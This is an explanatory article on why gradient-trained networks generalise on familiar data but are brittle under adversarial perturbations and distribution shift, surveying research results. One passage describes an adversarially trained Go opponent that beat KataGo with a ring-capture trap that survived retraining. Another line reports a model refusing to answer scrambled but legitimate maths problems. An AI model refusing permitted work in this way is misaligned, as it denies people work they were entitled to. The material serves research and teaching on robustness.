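# Why stochastic gradient descent yields networks that generalise well in some dimensions but are brittle in others

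## What it means for a network to generalise and to be brittle

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples. Networks trained this way usually also do well on new examples of the same kind, which researchers call generalisation. Yet the same networks can fail when the inputs change in ways that people handle easily. An image classifier may lose most of its accuracy on pixelated photographs, or switch its answer after a change to the pixels that nobody can see. This is called brittleness, and its opposite is robustness. Nobody has a complete explanation of why one training procedure produces both generalisation and brittleness, but several partial explanations locate the cause in different parts of the procedure.

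### Training by gradient descent

The textbook procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ for the loss on one example, a number that is large when the output on input $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. The training loss is the average over all $n$ training examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

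SGD starts from random weights and repeats a single step many times:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is a small random batch of training examples, and $|B_t|$ is its size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The step size $\eta$, also called the learning rate, sets how far they move. If the batch is the whole training set, the method is called full-batch gradient descent, and only the starting weights are random. The gradient from a small batch matches the full-batch gradient on average but differs somewhat at each step, and this difference is the "noise" in SGD.

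People also use "SGD" loosely for any training that follows gradients. Here, "SGD" means the mini-batch algorithm and "gradient-based training" means the whole family, because a claim about batch noise is much narrower than a claim about following gradients. The distinction matters in practice because developers now train most large models with other members of the family, such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, and the newer Muon, which treats each matrix of weights as a whole. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) describes Adam as the de facto choice in several applications.

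Theorists often study another related process, gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights follow $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Gradient flow is easier to analyse, and *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes that far fewer proofs deal with the discrete steps used in practice. Gradient flow has no batches and no step size, so nothing proved about it can be an effect of either.

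### Fitting the data leaves the network undetermined

A network interpolates when it fits every training example, so that its training error, the share of training examples it gets wrong, is zero. Its test error, the share of held-out examples it gets wrong, can still take any value. A network is overparameterised when it has more weights than training examples, and such a network can usually interpolate with many different settings of its weights.

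Classical learning theory guarantees that training error and test error stay close if the learner chooses from a sufficiently limited set of functions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether even large networks are limited in this way in practice. They trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, which gave it about 33 weights per image. With the true labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random training labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training images, after only modestly longer training, but its accuracy on the test images was 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

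So the set of reachable functions is not small in the sense the theory requires. Explicit regularisation (deliberate measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights) does not explain the generalisation either. The network reached 85.75% test accuracy without these measures and 89.05% with weight decay and random cropping.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network of ReLU units (units that output $\max(0, z)$) with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. Their cropped CIFAR-10 images have $28 \times 28 \times 3 = 2{,}352$ numbers, so 102,352 weights are enough to memorise the 50,000 training images. If no two images are identical, another 20,000 weights are enough to also fit the 10,000 test images with a wrong label for each. That network would score 100% in training and 0% on the test, but its training error would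 be the same as that of a network that gets every training and test image right.

A linear model with two weights illustrates how gradient descent arrives at one solution when many fit the training data equally well. Its prediction is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it has one training example, the input $(2, 1)$ with target 5. The weights $(2, 1)$, $(0, 5)$ and $(2.5, 0)$ all fit perfectly, but on the new input $(0, 1)$ they predict 1, 5 and 0. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, arrives at $(2, 1)$. Every update adds a multiple of the training input $(2, 1)$ to the weights, so they can only move along that direction, and $(2, 1)$ is the only point on it that fits. It is also the shortest weight vector that fits, with a length of about 2.24, against 5 and 2.5 for the other two. Zhang and colleagues give the same argument for any number of examples.

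Implicit bias is the tendency of training to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others, even though the loss does not favour them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the cases where mathematicians have worked out what this bias is. They have not yet done so for many practical networks, including those with skip connections between layers.

Identifying the bias would not by itself explain generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images in one test on handwritten digits, the length of the shortest solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error halved. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue more generally that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions. They know of no theorem that derives good predictions from the simplicity of one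 particular function.

### Four questions about one network

"Does it work on new inputs?" covers at least four questions, and the answers for one network can differ widely.

1. How accurate is it on new examples from the same source as the training data? This is in-distribution generalisation, the thing an ordinary test set measures.
2. How accurate is it under natural distribution shift, when the data come from a different camera or another hospital, or show familiar objects in unfamiliar settings?
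3. What happens when a spurious feature stops working? D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, recount the case of a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. On photographs without ink that cue is gone.
4. How accurate is it under the worst small perturbation? Here somebody searches, separately for each input, for a slight change that makes the network wrong. An input altered in this way is an adversarial example.

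An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change chosen to make a network fail, whereas a shift in the data source may be large but is not chosen for its effect on the network. There is no reason to assume that one property of the network governs its response to both, so "the network is not robust" means almost nothing unless the writer specifies the change.

### Expected risk and robust risk

The contrast between ordinary accuracy and worst-case accuracy is easy to write down. Let $f(x)$ now be the label the network assigns, and let $D$ be the source of the data, a probability distribution over inputs and labels. The expected risk is the chance of an error on a fresh example:

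$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,]$$

The robust risk at radius $\varepsilon$ is the chance that an error lies anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of a fresh example:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\,]$$

Robust accuracy is $1 - R_\varepsilon(f)$, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call astuteness in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The robust risk is never below the expected risk, because $x' = x$ is allowed, but a low expected risk does not guarantee a low robust risk. Expected risk depends on $f$ only at inputs that $D$ produces, and a perturbed photograph may be one that no camera would produce. Changing $f$'s decisions on all inputs that $D$ never produces would leave $R(f)$ unchanged.

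An example with two classes in the plane shows how a classifier can generalise and still be brittle. Let the positive examples lie on the vertical segment $x_1 = 1$ and the negative ones on $x_1 = -1$, with $x_2$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The vertical line $x_1 = 0$ and the slanted line $x_1 = 0.99\,x_2$ both separate the classes with an expected risk of zero, but the slanted line passes within 0.01 of the corner at $(1, 1)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the vertical line still has a robust risk of zero, since every point is a full unit away from it. About 35% of the points lie within 0.5 of the slanted line, so a perturbation of that size could push them across. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) uses a similar picture to argue that a learner needs examples near the facing edges of the two classes to find the robust line, but not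 to find an accurate one.

Minimising expected risk therefore does not directly reduce robust risk, but it may do so indirectly through implicit bias, as it does for linear classifiers. Vardi's survey includes the theorem that, for these classifiers, gradient flow on the logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems, converges to the direction that separates the training points by the widest margin. In the example above, given enough training points, the widest-margin separator is the vertical line. If deep networks behaved like this, their brittleness to small perturbations would be much less puzzling.

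### The puzzle as an argument

The reasoning behind most research on the subject has this form:

1. Many weight settings fit the training data.
2. Some of them are robust as well as accurate.
3. Training arrives at settings that are accurate and not robust.
4. So something selects those settings over the robust ones.

The random-label experiment and the memorisation theorem support the claim that many parameter settings fit the training data. The claim that some of these settings are robust is less secure. If it is false for some task, nothing selected against robustness there, because no robust solution existed. It is false for a distribution that Yang and colleagues discuss, due to Tsipras and colleagues, on which any classifier with high ordinary accuracy must have low accuracy under small perturbations. In that distribution, one feature agrees with the label most of the time, and each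 of the others leans only slightly towards it, so a small shift in each can reverse them. The existence of a robust solution therefore has to be shown for each task.

Yang and colleagues argue that a robust and accurate classifier exists for common image collections. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack in experiments changes each pixel value by at most 0.031. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives the right answer everywhere within $r$ of every example, because a point that has moved by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other. This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists, with two reservations. First, the distances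 were measured only between images in the collections, after removing a handful of duplicates and mislabelled pictures from two of the four, and the classes as a whole may come closer together. Second, the rule requires knowing where each class lies, which no finite training set supplies.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training can lead to non-robust networks even when robust ones exist, for two-layer ReLU networks and training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. If each input has 10,000 numbers and is scaled to length 100, and no two inputs overlap by more than half of the maximum, then there is a network that classifies all of them correctly and that no perturbation shorter than 12.5 can fool on any of them. When the overlaps are much smaller and the training set is suitably large, though no larger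 than a fraction of the input dimension, gradient flow that fits the data converges to networks that a far shorter perturbation fools on every training example. But the robust network in the proof has one unit per training example, so it is close to a lookup table. It is robust around the training inputs, and the theorem doesn't address accuracy on new ones. Yang and colleagues do show that accuracy on new data and robustness are compatible, but they have no training method that achieves both.

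### What could be doing the selecting

Five main factors could explain why a network generalises well in some dimensions but is brittle in others: the noise from small batches, the dynamics of gradient descent itself, the architecture, the data, and the objective. Separating their effects requires changing one factor while holding the other four fixed, which is difficult.

To test the effect of batch noise, one compares SGD with full-batch training. In the setting of Vardi and colleagues' theorem, brittleness arises without this noise, because gradient flow has no batches. Testing the effect of gradient dynamics requires networks that fit the data but were not trained with gradients, for instance ones found by drawing random weights until a draw fits. According to Vardi's survey, most solutions that fit generalise badly, in which case gradient dynamics must favour the ones that generalise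 well. The volume hypothesis holds instead that most weight settings that fit generalise well, in which case the architecture explains generalisation before training begins. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, approach the question by estimating how probable it is that SGD arrives at a particular function that fits the training set, across a range of architectures.

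Zhang and colleagues' results show that architecture affects ordinary accuracy. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network of similar size on CIFAR-10, using SGD with momentum and no regularisation. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but the convolutional network reached 85.75% on the test images, while the fully connected network, with 1,735,178 weights, reached only 52.39%. Data also matters, since randomising the labels alone reduces test accuracy to chance. Neither comparison measures robustness, and the factor that makes a network accurate need not be the one that makes it brittle.

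Unlike the other candidate causes, the objective can make brittleness unavoidable. If ink marks in a photograph carry a doctor's judgement that the rest of the image lacks, the classifier with the lowest expected risk on that data must use the ink, and a better optimiser will only make it do so more reliably. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases from underspecified ones, in which several solutions are equally accurate and the loss does not favour any of them. Researchers can test whether the objective is the cause by changing it, for example through adversarial training, which computes the loss on worst-case perturbed inputs instead of clean ones or alongside them.

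Some of the selection is chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs, varying only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The seed explains that spread, but it hardly explains the 56-point drop that all the copies shared. Pixelation destroys information, but a larger network first trained on a far bigger image collection got 55.5% on the same pixelated images, so higher accuracy was possible. Because that network differed in both architecture and training data, we can't tell from this comparison which made the difference.

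## Which kinds of robustness rise with test accuracy

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 lost most of their accuracy on pixelated photographs, but a larger network with more training data lost much less. Networks that perform better in general also tend to be more robust to many changes in where the data come from, but not to small changes chosen to cause an error. Several other kinds of change fall in between.

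### Accuracy on new photographs follows a line

Researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so the high scores might have held only for those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the procedure used to build the original test set. They took photographs with similar upload dates from Flickr, the source of the originals, and gave online workers the original labelling task. Most models' accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

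If tuning to the old images were responsible, the most recent models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less. Across all the models, a straight line gave a good approximation of the new accuracy (in percent):

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

Each one-point gain in accuracy on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost to their original levels.

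Whether the better models count as more robust here depends partly on whether we measure the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in error. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the best model's accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker model's fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. But the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weaker model's slightly less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

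Rebuilt test sets are a mild kind of shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied larger shifts in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracies on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with the number $z$ below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where raw percentages can't keep following a straight line because they are bounded. The choice of scale matters even for the rebuilt ImageNet test set. An older method called Fisher vectors scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts 18.8% on the new images, whereas a line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 on the probit scale predicts about 25%.

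On that scale, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy among 219 ImageNet models on the rebuilt test set. The figure was 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years and were scored on the world region where they did worst. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, at 88% for models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% for models trained from scratch.

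Miller and colleagues also varied the model size, regularisation, optimiser settings, length of training and amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, these changes moved models along the line but rarely off it. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which don't use gradient descent, fell on the same line as deep networks, so the line does not depend on SGD or on anything else specific to neural networks. The standard theory of distribution shift does not predict the line either. It limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, given the distance between the two data sources, but a wide scatter of points would also satisfy that limit.

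### Effective robustness

Because a more accurate model usually scores better under shift anyway, a higher score under shift is not by itself a sign of any special robustness. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore measured how far a model lies above the line and called this its effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f))$$

Here $\beta$ is the accuracy under shift that the line predicts from ordinary accuracy. Recht and colleagues' line predicts that a network with 76% accuracy on the old images will get 64.2% on the new ones. Suppose two teams start with a network that matches this prediction, and each raises its accuracy on the new images by 4.4 points, to 68.6%. The first team also raises the network's accuracy on the old images to 80%, where the line predicts 68.6% on the new ones, so its effective robustness is zero. The second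 team leaves accuracy on the old images at 76%, so its network has an effective robustness of 4.4 points.

Taori and colleagues found that most techniques meant to improve robustness, including ones that helped against artificial corruptions, gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger and more varied data.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term in a second sense, for accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy. The two measures can rank models differently, because a model that only moves up Recht and colleagues' line can have a higher ratio. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, ResNet-152 has the higher ratio, 0.86 against AlexNet's 0.78, but AlexNet is slightly ahead when measured from the line, at 1.5 points against 0.3.

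The same problem arises when comparing two shifts. Language models that do well on one unfamiliar dataset may do well on another only because they are better models overall. To correct for this, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) subtracts the part of each score that ordinary performance predicts, then correlates what is left.

### Where the line breaks or slopes downward

The clearest failure in Miller and colleagues' experiments is on Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced it. The hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the training data don't show how a new hospital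 will do it.

Models' accuracies on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise also scattered away from the line, although their accuracies on images with artificial fog followed it closely. Using a simplified model of the data, Miller and colleagues attributed the difference partly to covariance, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction and how they vary together. A shift that changes the covariance can weaken the link between accuracy on the original test data and accuracy on the shifted data.

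*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contain a spurious correlation, models' accuracies on different parts of the data form a moon-shaped curve instead of a line. Such correlations also undermine a method that uses how often pairs of models agree under shift to estimate their accuracy without labels. The agreement points lay above the accuracy points, so the method would overestimate accuracy.

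Accuracy under distribution shift can even fall as test accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label more often in training than under shift. When some training labels were wrong, models that were more accurate on the training source were less accurate under shift. The usual upward trend returned when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels, so the reversal depended on interpolation.

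The ability to recognise inputs unlike the training data may improve with test accuracy only up to a point. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that it improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50. Above that, the rank correlation between the two was −0.08, which is too weak to show that more accurate models are worse at this task but gives no sign of further improvement.

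### Networks that tie on the test set and then diverge

The spread on Camelyon17 is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe, in which different solutions do equally well on the test set and an arbitrary factor determines which one training produces. The accuracy of their 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied about 22 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones.

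The earlier linear model, trained on the input $(2, 1)$ with target 5, shows how this can happen. Training moves its weights only along $(2, 1)$, so the part of the starting weights perpendicular to that direction never changes. Training from $(0.4, -0.8)$ ends at $(2.4, 0.2)$, and training from $(-0.4, 0.8)$ ends at $(1.6, 1.8)$. Both solutions predict 5 on the training input and 10 on $(4, 2)$, but on $(1, -2)$ the first predicts 2 and the second predicts −2.

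If every input from the training source lies along $(2, 1)$, more data from that source won't settle the disagreement, and a held-out test set from that source won't reveal it. Real photographs vary at least a little in almost every direction, but where they vary little, they constrain the weights only weakly, and the random start can still matter. This would explain why accuracy on shifted data follows a line against test accuracy for some shifts but not others. A rebuilt test set mostly varies in the same ways as the training data, whereas slides stained at a new hospital may vary in ways the training data hardly did.

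Equal test accuracy can also hide what a network relies on. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue, then trained others on versions with all spatial detail removed, leaving only an average spectrum. Test accuracy changed by less than half a point, but the two sets of networks agreed on only 84% of images. With ordinary stained tissue, the same procedure lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Test accuracy alone would not have shown how little the networks trained on the full infrared images used shape and texture.

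Adapting a trained network to new data without labels can make the problem worse. One common method adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, which lowers their entropy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of such a method on blurred ImageNet photographs, each with a different random seed. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

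### Inputs chosen to cause an error

Higher test accuracy from ordinary training barely improves robustness to worst-case perturbations. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier typically gets more than 90% of clean test images right. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.031, its accuracy falls close to zero, and it stays there even if clean accuracy rises by a few points. The accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed.

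Good performance under random noise is a poor guide to robustness to an attacker, as a simple calculation shows. A CIFAR-10 image consists of $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers. Suppose that, near some image, the correct class leads its closest rival by a score of 0.5, and that this lead changes linearly, with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 on each number. Moving every number by 0.031 in a random direction typically changes the lead by $0.031 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.017$. If an attacker chooses every direction to reduce the lead, it falls by $0.031 \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.95$, and the classifier gets the image wrong. The attacker's change moves the lead about 55 times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

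The same gap between typical and worst-case performance exists outside image classification. KataGo, a program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Starting in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. This opponent won nearly all its games against KataGo, although it was easy for amateurs to beat. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring, a danger that KataGo consistently misjudged. Human players learned the strategy and beat KataGo with it too.

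KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which largely stopped the original attack. But when Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) trained new opponents against the repaired program, they also won, some with variations on the same trap. Neither several rounds of attack and retraining nor a different network architecture ended the problem. Each retrained version could handle the attacks it had been trained on, but a new search found others. Perhaps self-play produced too few of these positions for KataGo to learn them, since strong players rarely reach them.

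### Language models under reworded and altered questions

Researchers can test a language model's robustness by rewording a question without changing its meaning. In one well-known test of earlier models, trivial changes to a prompt's layout moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Recent controlled studies find much smaller effects on average accuracy, but there is considerable variation around that average.

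*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. A language model wrote several versions of each question. The researchers discarded versions that stayed too close to the original wording or failed two automatic checks of meaning, and human readers agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers turned off random sampling in the models' answers to rule out chance variation. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by 5 points or less. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

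Individual answers were much less stable. On one set of factual questions, a small Qwen 3 model was as accurate on the original wording as it was by majority vote across all the wordings. The majority verdict still differed from the original one on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Stronger models were steadier on mathematics. The smallest Qwen 3 model gave conflicting results on 48% of GSM8K problems, and the largest on 16%. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures do not describe the newest systems.

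Changing a problem's tone may reduce accuracy more than plain rewording does. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, rewrote problems to sound angry, sad or excited while keeping every quantity, and accuracy across 18 models fell by 2 to 10 points. Rewriting the problems in a neutral tone recovered most of the loss, and unemotional paraphrases caused no consistent drop. Faghih and colleagues, however, found that paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy on GSM8K by 4 to 6 points. Some of their paraphrases also changed the tone, which may explain part of the difference.

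Models that score the same on a set of problems can score differently when the problems are altered. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.1%. On ten new inputs for each program, GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%. Renaming the variables lowered GPT-5.2's score to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 98%. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, scored 96.8% on the original inputs and 96.6% on the new ones.

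GPT-5.2 may have partly memorised the benchmark, but its 99.1% score depended on the exact prompt as well as the exact problems. When the researchers added instructions about data types and error messages, it scored only 76% on the original inputs, and the gap between the original and new inputs disappeared. Whether or not it had memorised any of the benchmark, its original score was a poor guide to how well it would do after a small change.

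Harsher changes barely reduce the accuracy of some frontier models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing the words or writing them in a zigzag. Each prompt included the rule for undoing the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about 50% for some smaller open models. Claude 4.6 Opus's accuracy fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer, so its score is a poor measure of its ability to reason through the scrambling.

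In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on clean text, about 91%, but was not correspondingly robust to typing errors. With extended reasoning switched on, it lost 14.7 points under simulated keyboard errors, more than any other frontier configuration tested. By contrast, Faghih and colleagues had found that longer reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent when questions were reworded. The typing test used only 100 examples per condition, so it needs repeating.

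Small samples are a wider problem now that the best models answer nearly everything correctly. *Magenta* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the AIME 2026 problems lowered one large model's accuracy from 90.0% to 86.7% and a smaller one's from 80.0% to 70.0%. The competition has 30 problems, so the large model solved one fewer and the smaller model three fewer.

The table shows which kinds of robustness rise with test accuracy. Its rows on image classifiers and KataGo draw mainly on work from before 2025, and those on language models on studies from 2026.

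| Kind of change | Effect on accuracy | Does better test accuracy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | Falls by about 11 to 14 points | Yes, almost exactly along a line |
| Satellite images from later years; wildlife photographs from new cameras | Usually falls | Usually, though the line is looser for wildlife |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | Anywhere from 50% to 95% for models with 95% on familiar hospitals | Not reliably |
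| Spurious colour cue becomes less reliable | Depends on the strength of the cue and the quality of the labels | Yes with clean labels; the relation reverses if networks fit wrong labels |
| Worst small change to an image | Falls from over 90% to near zero | Hardly at all under ordinary training |
| Opponent trained to beat a Go program | From superhuman play to losing nearly every game | No; retraining stops known attacks but not new ones |
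| Reworded question | Usually moves by 5 points or less, but many single answers change | Partly; stronger models are steadier on mathematics |
| New program inputs or renamed variables | From almost no loss to more than 20 points | Not reliably; models that tie on the original can differ widely |
| Scrambled text with the rule supplied | Falls by 3% to 8% for two frontier models, about 50% for some open ones | Often, though refusals can hide it |
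| Typing errors | Falls by up to 15 points on average for frontier models | Not in proportion |

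## Whether good generalisation depends on stochastic gradient descent

People often credit SGD with the good generalisation of the networks it trains, but views of its role differ, and each needs its own test. The narrowest claim is that the noise from small batches is necessary. A broader claim is that following gradients is necessary, with or without noise. The opposing view is that the method hardly matters, because almost any procedure that fits the training data would produce a network that generalises.

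### Training without batch noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, compared SGD with full-batch training by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With SGD on batches of 128 images, the network classified 95.70% of held-out images correctly. With the same settings but gradients computed over all 50,000 training images, accuracy was 75.42%.

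Most of that drop had little to do with noise. SGD makes 117,000 updates in 300 passes through the data, while full-batch training makes only 300. Training for ten times as many passes, with a gentler learning-rate schedule, raised full-batch accuracy to 87.36%. Training was still unstable, so the researchers also clipped the gradient, shortening it to a length of 0.25 whenever it was longer, without changing its direction. Accuracy rose to 93.85%, so together the changes closed about nine-tenths of the original gap.

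The rest of the gap came from a subtler effect of small batches. Because SGD takes steps of finite size, it behaves on average roughly as if it were following infinitely small steps on a slightly different loss:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \|g_j\|^2$$

Here $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are the gradients of the $k$ batches that make up the training set. The extra term penalises weights at which individual batches have large gradients, even if those gradients cancel out. Suppose there is one weight and two batches, with gradients 3 and −3. The full-batch gradient is zero, so full-batch descent stops there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty for SGD is $0.1/4 \times 9 = 0.225$, which favours moving to a point where both gradients are small.

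Geiping and colleagues added this penalty to full-batch training, computing it over fixed groups of images so that it introduced no randomness. With groups of 32 images and a doubled learning rate, the network reached 95.68%, almost exactly the same as with SGD. Adding the penalty to SGD itself made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already has the penalty's effect. Adding simple random noise to full-batch training worked much less well, reaching 61% with one kind of noise and 79% with another.

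These runs still cropped and flipped the images at random. To remove that randomness too, the researchers made ten fixed, altered copies of each image in advance, so nothing in full-batch training was random after the choice of starting weights. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same copies reached 95.20%. With random cropping and flipping, full-batch training also slightly beat SGD on three other architectures and scored half a point lower on a fourth.

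Batch noise is therefore not necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10. SGD's implicit bias may still matter, because the experiment's penalty reproduces part of that bias and every run used gradients.

### SGD can reach solutions that generalise badly

If SGD were strongly biased towards solutions that generalise, it should find one from almost any starting point. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested this in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* by deliberately choosing a bad starting point. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then switched to the original images with the correct labels and continued training with plain SGD.

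On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way fitted every correct training label but reached only 56.0% accuracy on the test images, against 84.8% from an ordinary random start. In other experiments, test accuracy dropped by as much as 40 points. The network stayed close to its bad starting point, as its weights moved a distance equal to 21% of their final length during training on the correct labels, compared with 95% from a random start. Small changes to the weights were enough to fit the correct labels, and SGD made no larger ones.

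Common additions to plain SGD removed the effect of the bad start. With data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images), a penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, the network reached 95.3% from either start. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters much more than most explanations of generalisation allow. But in their experiments, momentum alone brought the badly started network to 89.0%, against 89.2% from a random start. Momentum does not penalise complicated functions, so part of the recovery may have come simply from the weights moving further from their starting point.

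The result shows that not every procedure that fits the training data generalises well, and that SGD's own bias is too weak to overcome a bad initialisation. However, it gives little evidence of how common bad solutions are, because the researchers had to construct an initialisation that led to one.

### Guess and check

Guess and check draws random weights until a network fits every training example, so it samples typical solutions that fit the data. Because it uses no gradients, the result depends only on the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights. If the volume hypothesis is right, most of the networks it finds should generalise well.

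Guess and check needs too many random draws to be feasible for a training set of ordinary size. If a random network had an even chance of getting each two-class example right, one draw in $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ would fit 16 examples, but only one in about 4.3 billion would fit 32.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), reported that networks found by guess and check were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD on the same few examples. Networks trained by pattern search, which changes the weights step by step without computing gradients, were also about as accurate. They concluded that the implicit bias does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

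Peleg and Hein (*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, 2024) repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average accuracy on test images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they scaled the starting weights in the standard way, the average for SGD rose to 96.3%, while the average for guess and check hardly changed.

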